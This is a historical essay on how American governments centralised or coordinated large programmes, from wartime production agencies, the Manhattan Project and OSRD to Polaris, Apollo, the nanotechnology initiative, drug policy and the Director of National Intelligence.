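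Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, wanted similar power over oil. Roosevelt had named him Petroleum Coordinator in May 1941, which let him advise some 20 agencies but not give them orders. In August 1942 Ickes proposed a new post that would control oil prices and allocate tankers and railway tank cars. The other agencies objected. The transport director did not see how he could run the railways sensibly if somebody else controlled part of the traffic. After four months of negotiation, Ickes could direct the oil companies' production and refining, but the War Production Board kept control of materials and the price office of prices. A government can put one person in charge of each product or one in charge of each function, such as transport, but if it does both, their responsibilities will overlap and they will keep coming into conflict.

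Britain had gone further with aircraft in May 1940, when Winston Churchill created a Ministry of Aircraft Production under Lord Beaverbrook, a newspaper owner. Beaverbrook put five types of aircraft ahead of everything else and took materials and machine tools that other ministries were counting on. Monthly fighter output roughly doubled between April and July, in time for the Battle of Britain.

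Historians disagree about how much credit Beaverbrook deserves for the increase in aircraft production. The Air Ministry had planned the factories and much of the increase before he arrived, and an aircraft factory takes more than two months to build. But he got damaged aircraft repaired faster and persuaded firms to finish what they had on hand. As a result, work on newer types, including heavy bombers, fell behind, and suppliers to the Army and Navy lost materials. That was probably a reasonable trade while Britain expected an invasion within weeks, but it became a worse one once the danger had receded. Beaverbrook left the Ministry of Aircraft Production in the spring of 1941.

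### The Truman Committee

Congress had its own check on all these agencies. In March 1941 the Senate set up the Special Committee Investigating the National Defense Program under Harry Truman, then a senator from Missouri. It could summon officials and publish its findings, but it could not cancel contracts or give orders.

The committee was good at noticing when real authority differed from official authority. Nelson was formally Jeffers's superior, but the committee reported that Nelson had only "tenuous authority" over him. It found the rules linking the oil administrator to Nelson "confusing even on paper". It also backed civilian control of the economy when the armed services tried to take over.

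The Senate committee's independence mattered most where the War Production Board was weak. In 1942 the War Department began the Canol project to supply fuel for the Alaska Highway in case of a Japanese attack, without considering cheaper ways of getting it. The project included oil wells in northern Canada, a pipeline to Whitehorse and a refinery. The board's civilians could criticise the project, but they could hardly overrule the Army on what it needed to defend Alaska. The committee published a report on the project in January 1944, after the danger from Japan had faded and the department had spent most of the money.

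The committee also pressed for stronger central control. Truman and his colleagues wanted a War Mobilization Board and threatened to create one by law if Roosevelt did not act (Gropman, 1996, *McNair Paper 50, Chapter 8*).

### The assistant president

Roosevelt already had a model in James Byrnes, who had left the Supreme Court in October 1942 when Roosevelt made him Director of Economic Stabilization, to hold down prices and wages. Byrnes worked in the White House with a few assistants. The Bureau compared his office to a court of appeal, because he usually waited until two agencies disagreed and then decided between them. By early 1943 he was also settling disputes among the czars over whose programme was more urgent. Nelson could not do this well, because other agency heads went around him to Congress or the president, and Roosevelt had less and less time for the home front.

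On 27 May 1943, Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization through *Executive Order 9347*. Byrnes, who had drafted the order, became the office's director. The order allowed him to settle most disputes between agencies over production, supply and transport, and to issue directives. Agencies had to follow these directives and give him the information he needed. He remained subject to the president.

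Of the six powers a director may hold, Byrnes had strong forms of two: information and the final say. He signed no production contracts and ran no factories. The War Production Board still divided up materials, and the services still bought weapons. The order also gave him an advisory committee of senior officials, but he found it more useful to call in the agencies with a stake in a question.

One of Byrnes's first large cases was a dispute over workers. The War Production Board thought it should decide which factories got scarce labour, and the War Manpower Commission thought its own order gave it that right. In September 1943 his office issued a directive that set up special arrangements for assigning workers in crowded areas of the West Coast, and the government later extended them to other regions.

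Placing a director above the agencies also left the directors below him with less authority. Chester Davis, the Food Administrator, had expected direct access to the president and authority to match his responsibilities. Other officials worked out a food subsidy without consulting his staff, and he learned of it from the radio. He protested, and by the end of June 1943 he had left his post. Congress was still trying to create a food czar that month. Roosevelt called the idea absurd, because a czar might send perishable food by rail ahead of aircraft and munitions for the front.

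American military output rose from $8.5 billion in 1941 to $60 billion in 1944, according to EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II*. Much of the rise came before Byrnes's appointment or from plants already under construction by then. It is disputed whether appointing a director earlier would have raised output. Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* blamed lost output on the slow start, noting that almost four years passed between the creation of the first planning body, in August 1939, and that of the Office of War Mobilization. The Bureau had argued earlier that strong central direction was neither essential nor politically possible before Pearl Harbor.

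The Bureau is persuasive about the politics of 1940, when Roosevelt could hardly have appointed an industrialist over labour's objections. Its argument is a weaker excuse for the delay in replacing priority ratings. Britain was already allocating its steel, but the American committee that recommended copying the British system did not report until September 1942, nine months after Pearl Harbor.

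## What did the Manhattan Project centralise, and what did it leave to others?

The Manhattan Project began under committees of civilian scientists rather than one director. For most of its first three years, these committees gave universities contracts to study uranium, and the Army took over only when the work needed factories.

### From a committee to a general

In October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs told Roosevelt about a letter from Albert Einstein, who thought a uranium bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up the Uranium Committee, made up of civilians and officers, to study the question, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an Energy Department history (Gosling, 2010). The committee had no budget, and its first grant was $6,000 from the Army and Navy for experimental materials.

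In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution in Washington, persuaded Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee. It took over the uranium work and had its own money, so the scientists no longer depended on the armed services. A year later Roosevelt placed it inside a larger Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), with Bush as director. OSRD could pay for engineering development as well as research, and Bush reported directly to the president. By November 1941 the uranium scientists had approval for 16 projects, costing about $300,000 in total.

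Spending then grew quickly. In December 1941 Bush expected pilot plants to cost $4 million or $5 million, and wanted the Army to take over once full-scale construction began. That month James Conant told the uranium section to make an all-out effort, according to Atomic Archive's copy of the government's 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. In June 1942 Bush gave the Army responsibility for engineering design, materials and the choice of sites, with about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget. OSRD kept university research and pilot plants, with about $30 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

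Army funding did not speed up the project at first. Colonel James Marshall, the Army's first head of the project, put off choosing a production site. Y-12's *General Groves takes charge*, a history from one of the project's own plants, describes Bush's growing frustration. On 17 September 1942 the Army gave the job to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he moved to acquire the site in Tennessee and secured a higher priority for the project.

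Marshall and Groves led the same organisation with much the same formal backing, so the contrast between them suggests that the choice of director mattered a great deal. However, Bush and Conant had also been pressing the Army's leaders for faster action, which would have helped anyone who took over that September.

### The top rating, used sparingly

Groves described how he got the higher priority in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962). He asked Donald Nelson, the chairman of the War Production Board, to sign a letter allowing the project to use AAA, the highest rating. Nelson refused, but signed after Groves said he would have to recommend that the president abandon the project because the board would not cooperate.

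The project's general priority rating in 1942 was AA-3, the same as for other war construction, partly because a higher one would have attracted attention. From 26 September, its officers could assign AAA to any single item that would otherwise arrive too late. The priorities history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army unit that ran the project, calls this power the only one of its kind. Early in 1943, for example, the project needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80% of the company's orders already had an AA-1 rating. An AA-3 order would have waited behind all of them, so the project raised its order to AAA.

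The War Production Board normally wanted a detailed reason for each AAA rating. The project's officers could not give one without revealing secrets, so the board let the project's liaison officer in Washington approve the requests and report each one within 24 hours. He could have abused this arrangement, but the total value of AAA orders seems modest, at just over $77 million by March 1946, or about 4% of the whole project's cost by the end of 1945.

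Even so, the project sometimes did better by bargaining. Early in 1944 its weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, needed 70 machine tools, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. Groves's officers heard that the Brewster aircraft plant on Long Island was losing its contracts. They stationed a man in the plant to stop anyone else removing the tools, kept Army trucks ready, and held many meetings with the Navy, which wanted some of the same machines. They got all 70, partly by helping the others who wanted the machines find what they needed.

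The electromagnets for one of the uranium plants needed so much copper that making them would have disrupted shell production, so the project borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury and used that instead.

### A small committee above Groves

Groves answered to a Military Policy Committee, which senior officials created on 23 September 1942. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had suggested seven or nine members, but Groves wanted three because he could keep three people well informed, according to *Military Policy Committee* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Bush chaired the committee, with Conant as his alternate, and the Army and Navy each had one senior officer on it. The committee had general charge of developing the bomb and planning its use. Groves attended its meetings and had "executive charge".

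One of the committee's first jobs was to get him more power. In December 1942, *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942) asked for $315 million on top of the $85 million already available. The committee also wanted the highest priorities for materials and workers, permission to sign contracts for more money than the project had, and a government promise to cover contractors' losses from unusual hazards. It warned that without the highest priorities, delays might make the project not worth continuing as part of the war effort. Roosevelt approved the programme later that month.

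The committee also discussed wider questions. In May 1943, according to Makhijani, it considered where to use the first bomb and what story to leak to make people living near Los Alamos less curious. But Groves gradually came to know much more about the work than the committee's members did. In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, he recalled one of them telling him that this had made the committee "completely ineffective". Groves disagreed, replying that the committee's support showed Stimson and the president that they could trust him, and that its members could ask them to remove him if they became dissatisfied.

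This gave Groves a great deal of freedom, but somebody could still have him dismissed. However, the members relied mostly on Groves for their information, so they might have been slow to notice a reason to dismiss him. Congress knew even less. In June 1943 the Truman Committee asked about a huge construction project in Washington State, where the Army was building its plutonium plant. Stimson asked Truman not to pursue the matter, and Truman agreed.

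### Four routes to bomb material

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it using a weight difference of about 1%. Plutonium was easier to separate, but it was a new element that the project had to make in nuclear reactors. Nobody knew which approach would be quicker.

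No one knew how much material a bomb required, either. In October 1942 Groves asked the scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate was. He expected an error of perhaps 25% or 50%, and was horrified to hear that the estimate was correct only to within a factor of ten. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the passage of his memoir in which he compares himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

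In May of that year, Conant had argued for keeping five methods going, because dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse". The Policy Committee had hoped to narrow these to one or two by December. It dropped the centrifuge, apart from some research, but did not feel safe keeping fewer than three. A team of engineers reviewing the options thought gaseous diffusion had the best overall chance and reactors might be quickest. They considered the electromagnetic method impractical unless each unit could produce about five times as much. The committee still paid for a small electromagnetic plant, which Groves later expanded enormously.

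| Route | Plant and operator | Construction estimate, December 1942 | Cost by the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion: pump uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster | K-25, Tennessee; Union Carbide | $150 million | $512 million |
| Electromagnetic: send charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of lighter ones more | Y-12, Tennessee; Tennessee Eastman | $10 million, for a small plant | $478 million |
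| Thermal diffusion: put liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot wall and a cold one, so that lighter molecules drift to the hot side | S-50, Tennessee; H. K. Ferguson | Not in the plan | $16 million |
| Plutonium: make it in reactors and extract it chemically | Hanford, Washington; DuPont | $100 million | $390 million |

The Manhattan Project had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, nearly five times the December 1942 estimate of $400 million. The final costs, which include running the plants, come from *The New World* (1962), the Atomic Energy Commission's official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. They had access to classified files, but The President and the Bomb, a website on nuclear history, warns that Hewlett's books were a first draft that the commission's officials could alter. The project employed more than 125,000 people at its peak and, because of high turnover,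 around 500,000 in total, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club.

The schedule held up much better than the budget. According to the December report, there was a good chance of producing bombs by mid-1945. Groves deliberately spent more money to save time, and Lenfle quotes him as saying that if one method was good and another promising, they should build both. He also started building factories before the research behind them was finished. Modern project managers are taught to complete one phase before starting the next, and they react with distaste when they hear this, according to a paper co-written by Lenfle and quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020).

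### Contractors with minds of their own

Groves decided which plants to build and how urgently, but companies and universities did most of the work. The University of Chicago worked on reactors, Columbia on gaseous diffusion and Berkeley on the electromagnetic method. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos. The reviewing engineers had advised the Army to give experienced firms full responsibility for the plants and enough authority to carry it out.

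Contractors had a say in engineering decisions, as DuPont's work on the plutonium plant shows. Groves asked the company's president, Walter Carpenter, to take on the plant, and its executive committee agreed while knowing very little about it, according to the Nuclear Museum. DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs. Its engineers insisted on adding about 500 fuel channels to the 1,500 in the physicists' reactor design, which some of the physicists thought a waste of time. The first reactor started up in September 1944 but soon shut down because xenon, a fission product, was absorbing neutrons. Loading the extra channels with fuel solved the problem. If DuPont had simply followed the physicists' design, the project might have lost months.

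Groves's biographer Robert Norris argues that histories focus too much on a few scientists and too little on the Army's engineering and construction. The project's spending supports his view. Los Alamos, the best-known part, cost $74 million, about 4% of the total.

### How the losing methods became one production line

By the spring of 1944 neither the K-25 plant nor the Y-12 plant could enrich uranium well enough. A Navy programme that Groves did not control offered a possible solution. Philip Abelson, a physicist there, had been developing thermal diffusion, partly because the Navy was interested in nuclear power for submarines. The Manhattan Project had set the method aside because it could not produce bomb-grade uranium by itself.

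In June 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested that a thermal diffusion plant could enrich uranium slightly before the other plants enriched it further. Groves sent a committee to look at Abelson's work, then hired H. K. Ferguson to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant in 90 days, next to K-25's power station.

Even slight enrichment was useful. Suppose an electromagnetic plant can process a fixed weight of uranium each day. If its feed contains 0.86% uranium-235 instead of 0.72%, each kilogram contains about 19% more uranium-235, so the plant's output rises by roughly that much without any new machines.

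Early in 1945, S-50 and K-25 each sent slightly enriched uranium to Y-12. By April, K-25 was working well enough for engineers to run the three plants in series, from S-50 to K-25 to Y-12. Y-12, the electromagnetic plant that the reviewers had doubted, did the last stage of enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb.

Lenfle argues that economists drew too simple a lesson from the project. Nelson, the RAND economist, used it as an example of running several methods until one proved best, and in the usual calculations for parallel paths, each path likewise either succeeds or fails. At the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, engineers succeeded by combining methods that were inadequate separately. If the project had closed down its weaker methods early, they would have had less to combine.

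The episode supports both kinds of coordination. Thermal diffusion survived because the Navy had its own budget and reasons for continuing the work. But a director who controlled all the other plants could put it to use within months, which would have been difficult if each plant had belonged to a separate agency.

### The bomb design that failed

Los Alamos was a move towards centralisation. In 1942 small groups at universities around the country were studying bomb design, and their work was hard to coordinate, so Groves and Oppenheimer gathered it in one laboratory the following year. They continued to work on several designs there, though.

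The first choice for the bomb was a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. A smaller group worked on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. A still smaller group studied a hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples made in a particle accelerator. The neutrons this released would start the chain reaction before a gun-type bomb could bring its two pieces of plutonium together, and the bomb would fizzle. By July Oppenheimer and Groves had accepted that the plutonium gun would never work. Unless implosion worked, the Hanford plant would be useless for the war.

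Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in about two weeks, and by August most of it was working on implosion. New divisions took over the physics of the plutonium core and the design of the explosives, and committees coordinated them. He could do this quickly because the scientists worked for one laboratory in one place. Moving them between universities with separate contracts would probably have taken longer. He could also build on a year of research by the implosion group. The laboratory settled the design at the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July.

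### What secrecy cost

Groves wanted each person to know everything their own job required and nothing more. He called this compartmentalisation "the very heart of security", and thought it also kept people out of one another's work. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves considered the scientists' contribution crucial, but only one of many critical parts of the project. On that view, a physicist at one site had little need to know what engineers were doing at another.

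The policy nearly caused an accident at Oak Ridge. In 1944 Oppenheimer sent the physicist Emilio Segrè to inspect the plants, where Segrè found workers storing uranium solutions in ways that might have started a chain reaction. The staff had heard roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller amount is dangerous in water. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that he had to get special permission to explain the danger to the plant's engineers.

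Compartmentalisation also delayed the use of thermal diffusion. The Army's project had little contact with the Navy's, so Oppenheimer did not learn how far Abelson had got with the method until the spring of 1944. Ten years later, Groves told a government hearing that one of his greatest regrets was not considering the method earlier as one stage of a longer process.

Los Alamos was more open, because Oppenheimer insisted on a weekly meeting where scientists from different groups could discuss the whole problem. Groves disliked the meetings, but they must have made the change to implosion easier, since people from the gun programme already knew something about the alternative. But Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked at Los Alamos, were passing its secrets to the Soviet Union. Leo Szilard, who had helped write Einstein's letter, argued that compartmentalisation slowed the project.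 It clearly did so with thermal diffusion and the uranium solutions, though the overall delay is hard to estimate. It is also unclear how much more the spies would have learned without compartmentalisation.

### OSRD, the distributed design of the same war

Bush's office, OSRD, kept running dozens of other programmes after the Army took over the bomb project. Gross and Sampat observe in *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* that people who want to copy America's wartime research often have the Manhattan Project in mind, even though it came out of a broader effort that OSRD managed.

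OSRD did most of its work by contract. Committees of scientists, each covering a subject such as radar or explosives, asked the armed services what they needed, chose a university or company, and recommended a contract to Bush. Contractors recovered their costs but made no profit. Most could keep the patents on their inventions, as long as the government could use them for free. By the end of the war OSRD had signed more than 2,200 contracts and spent over $500 million, including more than $100 million at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

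Bush controlled this budget, so OSRD was centralised in one respect. But the Army and Navy kept their own laboratories and decided which inventions to buy, and he could not overrule them. His office helped develop the DUKW, an amphibious truck that the Army did not much want until one rescued the crew of a stranded Coast Guard boat in a storm in December 1942.

Three of its programmes show how much the arrangements could vary.

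Radar research was the most concentrated. In the autumn of 1940 British scientists brought the cavity magnetron to the United States. It produced powerful short radio waves and made it possible to fit good radar in an aircraft. OSRD's predecessor set up a laboratory at MIT to develop it. The staff grew to nearly 4,000, about the size of a large company's research department, and designed roughly half of the radar the United States used in the war. The armed services ordered most of the equipment directly from industry.

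The proximity fuze, a tiny radio set in the nose of a shell, detonated the shell close to its target, so gunners no longer had to hit an aircraft or guess when the shell would reach it. The fuze's parts had to survive being fired from a gun. A group under the physicist Merle Tuve designed it, mainly for the Navy, and several companies then made about 22 million fuzes.

Penicillin involved the most organisations. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Illinois found ways to grow much more of the mould, OSRD organised research and clinical trials, and from 1943 the War Production Board helped some 20 companies expand their factories. OSRD also paid for a large effort to make the drug chemically, in case fermentation proved too slow. That effort did not succeed during the war, but fermentation raised American production from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 6.8 trillion in 1945.

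Most of the Manhattan Project's $1.9 billion went on building and running factories, which OSRD left to others, so that figure is not directly comparable with OSRD's $500 million. The project spent about $144 million on Los Alamos and its other research, less than a third of OSRD's total. Central command therefore mattered most for things the contract system was not designed to do, such as acquiring large sites, building plants before anyone knew they would work, and linking them together. Both programmes relied heavily on universities and companies for the research itself.

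OSRD's influence lasted well beyond the war. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected data on all the inventions it funded to trace how local technology clusters developed afterwards. In the places and technical fields where OSRD had backed more invention, patenting rose during the war and stayed higher until at least the 1970s. High-tech businesses and employment grew there too. Gross and Sampat attribute this partly to the advantages firms and researchers gain from being near one another, which kept the clusters growing after the contracts ended.

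Bush's committees tended to choose universities and firms that were already strong, some of which would have grown anyway. Following each cluster from before the war partly corrects for this, but OSRD may still have picked places that were about to grow. Comparing places also doesn't show how much of the research was additional and how much had moved from elsewhere. Lasting effects were not unique to the contract system, since Los Alamos and Oak Ridge are still national laboratories.

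## What have peacetime directors achieved with and without control of the money?

The Manhattan Project and OSRD spent wartime money that Congress hardly examined. In peacetime, departments compete for money every year before committees that can refuse it. Some peacetime directors have run programme offices with their own budgets and contracts, while others have coordinated agencies that kept control of both.

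### Polaris

In 1955 the US Navy wanted to put ballistic missiles at sea, and two of its bureaus, Aeronautics and Ordnance, were already working on the idea. The Naval Submarine League credits Arleigh Burke, the new Chief of Naval Operations, with settling the matter by setting up a separate Special Projects Office. According to FAS, a Washington research group, the compromise was that the project formally went to Ordnance but its director, Rear Admiral William Raborn, came from Aeronautics.

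Normally, several bureaus would each have developed part of a new weapon. Raborn's office was responsible for the whole system, had its own budget and reported to the secretary of the Navy. In Time's *Rise of Polaris*, Burke called Raborn the only man in the Navy with "a blank check". Raborn began with $37 million and a staff of 45, according to Time. His control was limited, since Naval Reactors, the Navy's nuclear propulsion office, supplied the submarines' power plants and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied the warheads.

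The Navy had first joined the Army's Jupiter programme, but Jupiter was a large liquid-fuelled missile, and liquid fuel is dangerous inside a submarine. At the end of 1956 the Navy left to develop Polaris, a smaller, solid-fuelled missile. Companies did most of the work, and the office paid two of them to build rival navigation systems. It also asked Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory for a technical adviser and help with testing. Watson, writing for the laboratory, says its independence was one of the main reasons the office asked it.

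Raborn's original target was 1963, but the Navy moved it up to 1960 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The U.S. Navy's *Polaris System Speedup* (1960), a secret memo to senior officers that April, reported that 30 full-scale test missiles had flown. Four fully guided ones had missed by an average of less than half a nautical mile. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960, five years after the Navy created the office, and the fleet eventually grew to 41. The memo also called the nuclear device "proven", but by the mid-1960s engineers had found that a faulty safety mechanism might have stopped many early warheads from exploding.

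The office became famous for a planning method called the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, or PERT. Planners drew a network showing which tasks had to wait for others. For each task, engineers gave an optimistic time a, a most likely time m and a pessimistic time b, and the planners calculated an expected time of

(a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the estimates for building a guidance unit are 4, 6 and 14 weeks, which gives an expected time of 7. Testing it should take another 3 weeks. At the same time, another team needs 9 weeks to build a launcher. The missile needs both, so the PERT estimate is 10 weeks. The guidance work is on the "critical path" because any delay to it delays the whole missile, while the launcher can be a week late without delaying anything.

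This prediction is a little too optimistic, because either team might finish last. If testing could take 2 to 4 weeks and the launcher 7 to 11, and delays on the two paths are independent, the average wait is about 10.3 weeks. The error can be much bigger in a large programme, where any of many paths might be the slowest.

*The Polaris System Development* (Sapolsky, 1972) concludes that PERT was as much a way to protect the programme from outside interference as an effective management tool. Officials who believed that Raborn had found a scientific way to manage the work had less reason to impose their own controls. The management scholars Davies and Hobday, quoted in Laufer (2014), were harsher, writing that the office did not build Polaris with PERT and used it mainly to impress visitors. The order creating the office made Raborn independent, but he had to keep persuading people not to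 interfere.

*The Defense Acquisition Professional Reading List* (Pryce, 2011) summarises other ways Sapolsky found that supporters protected the programme. They presented Polaris as different from competing weapons, brought possible opponents into the programme, and gave up some short-term gains to keep long-term support. They also kept their technical goals modest. The first missile had a range of about 1,200 nautical miles instead of the planned 1,500, and the first submarine was an attack submarine that the shipyard had cut in two to insert a missile section. Raborn could choose an adequate missile in 1960 over a better one later, a choice that two rival bureaus would have found harder to agree on.

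### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked the country to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely before the end of the decade. NASA had its own budget for this, but its headquarters struggled to control its field centres. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, under Wernher von Braun, developed the rockets. The Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston managed the spacecraft, and a third centre in Florida handled launches. Many of the Houston engineers came from an older research agency whose laboratories had largely run themselves, and they wanted to keep that independence.

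James Webb, who ran NASA, and Brainerd Holmes, the first head of human spaceflight at its headquarters, hired General Electric to check reliability, provide test equipment and help fit the whole vehicle together. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's centres had no complaint about the company's work on reliability and testing. They were much less willing to let a contractor working for headquarters examine how their designs fitted together, because that could have become a way of supervising them.

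George Mueller took over in September 1963. *Where No Man Has Gone Before* reports that he soon asked two experienced officials to estimate Apollo's chances of reaching the Moon by 1970, and they said about one in ten.

*Moonport* records that NASA reorganised on 1 November so that all three centres reported to Mueller. Before then, the heads of the centres had reported to NASA's general management, so the head of human spaceflight could plan work but could not order the centres to do it. Mueller also brought in Air Force officers, including Samuel Phillips, who had run the Minuteman missile programme and became the director of Apollo.

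According to *The Program Management Concept*, Phillips's office had central authority over many functions, including design, purchasing, testing and operations. Each centre set up an Apollo office with the same divisions as his, so a test manager in Houston had an obvious counterpart in Washington. *Searching for Order* describes the plan Phillips issued in January 1965, which assigned every major part of the programme to a centre or company and explained how to propose and approve changes. The centres still employed most of NASA's engineers and supervised the contractors, but they had much less freedom to act independently.

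Mueller used his authority to change how NASA tested its rockets. Von Braun's team usually tested one stage at a time, with dummy stages on top, and added another live stage once the first had worked. Mueller wanted "all-up" testing, in which the first flight of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, would have three live stages and a working spacecraft. Some engineers at Marshall thought this reckless.

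If each of three stages has a 90% chance of working, an all-up flight, which tests them all at once, has a 73% chance of success. Testing them one at a time takes at least three flights. If the first stage fails, engineers learn about as much either way, but an all-up test also destroys the expensive upper stages. All-up testing therefore makes sense when time is short and the parts have already done well in ground tests.

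The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967. The second, in April 1968, had engine failures and severe vibration, but NASA put a crew on the third, which flew around the Moon that December. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Without all-up testing, NASA would probably have missed Kennedy's deadline.

Apollo would also have missed the deadline without an enormous budget. NASA's spending peaked at about 4.4% of the federal budget in 1966, and more than half of that spending went to Apollo. Central control did not prevent the programme's worst accident. Late in 1965 Phillips led a review that severely criticised North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft. In January 1967 a fire in one of its spacecraft killed three astronauts during a ground test. NASA's managers knew that the contractor had problems and could give it orders, but they had overlooked the danger of filling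 a cabin with pure oxygen and flammable materials.

### The Air Force's shorter chain

The Air Force gave its missile programme to Bernard Schriever, who opened an office near Los Angeles in July 1954. He lacked full control of contracts because another part of the service, the Air Materiel Command, kept authority over them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That command sent its own staff to work beside his.

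Schriever most needed a shorter chain of approval. Under a new arrangement in 1955, he took a single yearly plan to one committee in the Air Force and another in the office of the secretary of defence, instead of seeking approval from dozens of separate offices. The magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* traces this arrangement to a committee that included Schriever and was led by Hyde Gillette, a budget official.

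One of the missiles, Thor, reached its first operational squadron three and a half years after the programme began. Air & Space Forces Magazine compares this with the eight to ten years that development had traditionally taken. The comparison somewhat overstates the new system's advantage, since Thor was simpler than the Air Force's long-range missiles and used an engine from one of them. But it suggests that a director may not need to sign every contract himself if the people who do sign them work beside him and few others can stop the programme.

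### Adding up nanotechnology

The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which President Clinton announced in 2000, covers research on materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre, in fields from computer chips to medicine. Some 25 agencies take part. A committee of their representatives agrees on goals with support from a small office, but neither the committee nor the office pays for most of the research or can order an agency to do it.

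The National Nanotechnology Initiative's published budget is the total of what the agencies decide to spend on nanotechnology. Suppose the Energy Department starts a $50 million battery programme and judges that $10 million of it involves nanotechnology. The initiative's budget would rise by $10 million, though its coordinators would not have moved any money. Counted this way, the budget grew from $464 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010.

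This method can give a misleading picture of what agencies are doing. In 2008 GAO examined 119 projects that the agencies had counted as research on nanotechnology's health and environmental risks. It found that 22, with about 18% of the money, were not mainly about those risks. Agencies may want to look active on a subject that the White House considers important, and a coordinator who does not pay for the projects has little power to check their claims.

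Outside reviewers have generally thought the coordination useful but weak. In 2010 the president's science advisers judged that the initiative had greatly helped American nanotechnology. But its coordinating office did not have enough money or staff, and they wanted agencies to give it 0.3% of their nanotechnology spending. A few years later, the National Research Council's reviewers were still being asked to suggest how to define and measure success. In 2020 a National Academies panel supported continued coordination but called for a substantial redesign and warned that the United States was losing ground to other countries.

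The initiative did help agencies plan research together and open expensive laboratories to outside scientists. This may be about as much as a government should want from it. Nobody knew in 2000 which uses of nanotechnology would matter most, so it made sense to let many agencies fund their own ideas.

### Certifying drug budgets

Unlike the nanotechnology coordinators, the director of national drug control policy can require agencies to add to their budget requests. Agencies must show the director their proposed drug budgets, and the director certifies whether each one is adequate. If it isn't, the director tells the agency what to add, and the agency must include this in its request to the White House budget office. The president and Congress still decide what to fund.

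Barry McCaffrey used this power in November 1997, when he refused to certify the Defense Department's drug budget and asked for another $141 million. The department eventually agreed to part of the increase. The dispute embarrassed the administration, which helps explain why directors have rarely refused to certify a budget. Certification also works better for raising spending than for reducing it, because the test is only whether an agency is spending enough.

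The director's influence also depends on the president. The post has cabinet rank by law, but Reason (2009) reported that the Obama administration had removed it from the Cabinet. This reduced the director's political standing but did not change the director's legal powers.

American deaths from drug overdoses rose from about 17,000 in 1999 to nearly 108,000 in 2022. The office controls neither the supply of fentanyl nor most of the country's doctors and police, so it would be unfair to blame it for the rise. But it has no clear result to show that is comparable to Raborn's submarine.

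### The Director of National Intelligence

Before 2004 the head of the CIA was also the nominal leader of all the American intelligence agencies. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a separate Director of National Intelligence to make the agencies work together better. The Defense Department ran several of the largest agencies, and its allies in Congress secured a clause in the law protecting the existing powers of department heads.

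The director decides on the national intelligence budget that goes to the president, which gives the office more influence over money than the drug policy director has. But the director has much less room to change the budget once Congress has approved it. The 2004 law allowed the director to transfer money out of a department or agency without its head's consent only if the transfers in a year came to less than $150 million and less than 5% of its national intelligence money. The White House budget office also had to approve the transfers.

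The law also limited the director's power over staff. When the government set up a new national intelligence centre, the director could transfer up to 100 people to it in its first year. Other transfers could last up to two years and had to follow procedures that the department heads had accepted. The agencies still hired and managed most of their own people.

Dennis Blair, the third director of national intelligence, tested the limits of his authority in 2009. He issued an instruction claiming the right to choose the senior American intelligence representative in each foreign country, a role that had usually gone to the CIA's station chief. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA, told his staff to ignore it. The White House sided with Panetta, and Blair left the following year.

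The office had more success with a rule that made experience outside one's own agency a normal requirement for promotion to senior posts. This gave ambitious officials a reason to learn how other agencies worked. Sloan's bonus plan at General Motors had a similar purpose.

### White House czars

Most czars have weaker legal powers than either of these directors. In *Czars in the White House*, Vaughn and Villalobos (2015) examined cases from the 1970s energy czar to Barack Obama's appointees. They argue that presidents create czars to deal with political polarisation and the complexity of the federal government. This is more sympathetic than the usual account, in which presidents create czars to grab power.

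In *The Policy Czar Debate*, Vaughn and Villalobos (2012) found about as many successes as failures among Obama's early czars, and concluded that the political and organisational costs had outweighed the benefits. Opposition had grown so strong that they no longer thought it practical to use czars so prominently. In 2011, Obama quietly abolished some of his most disputed posts, including those for health care and climate policy, according to The Washington Times (2011).

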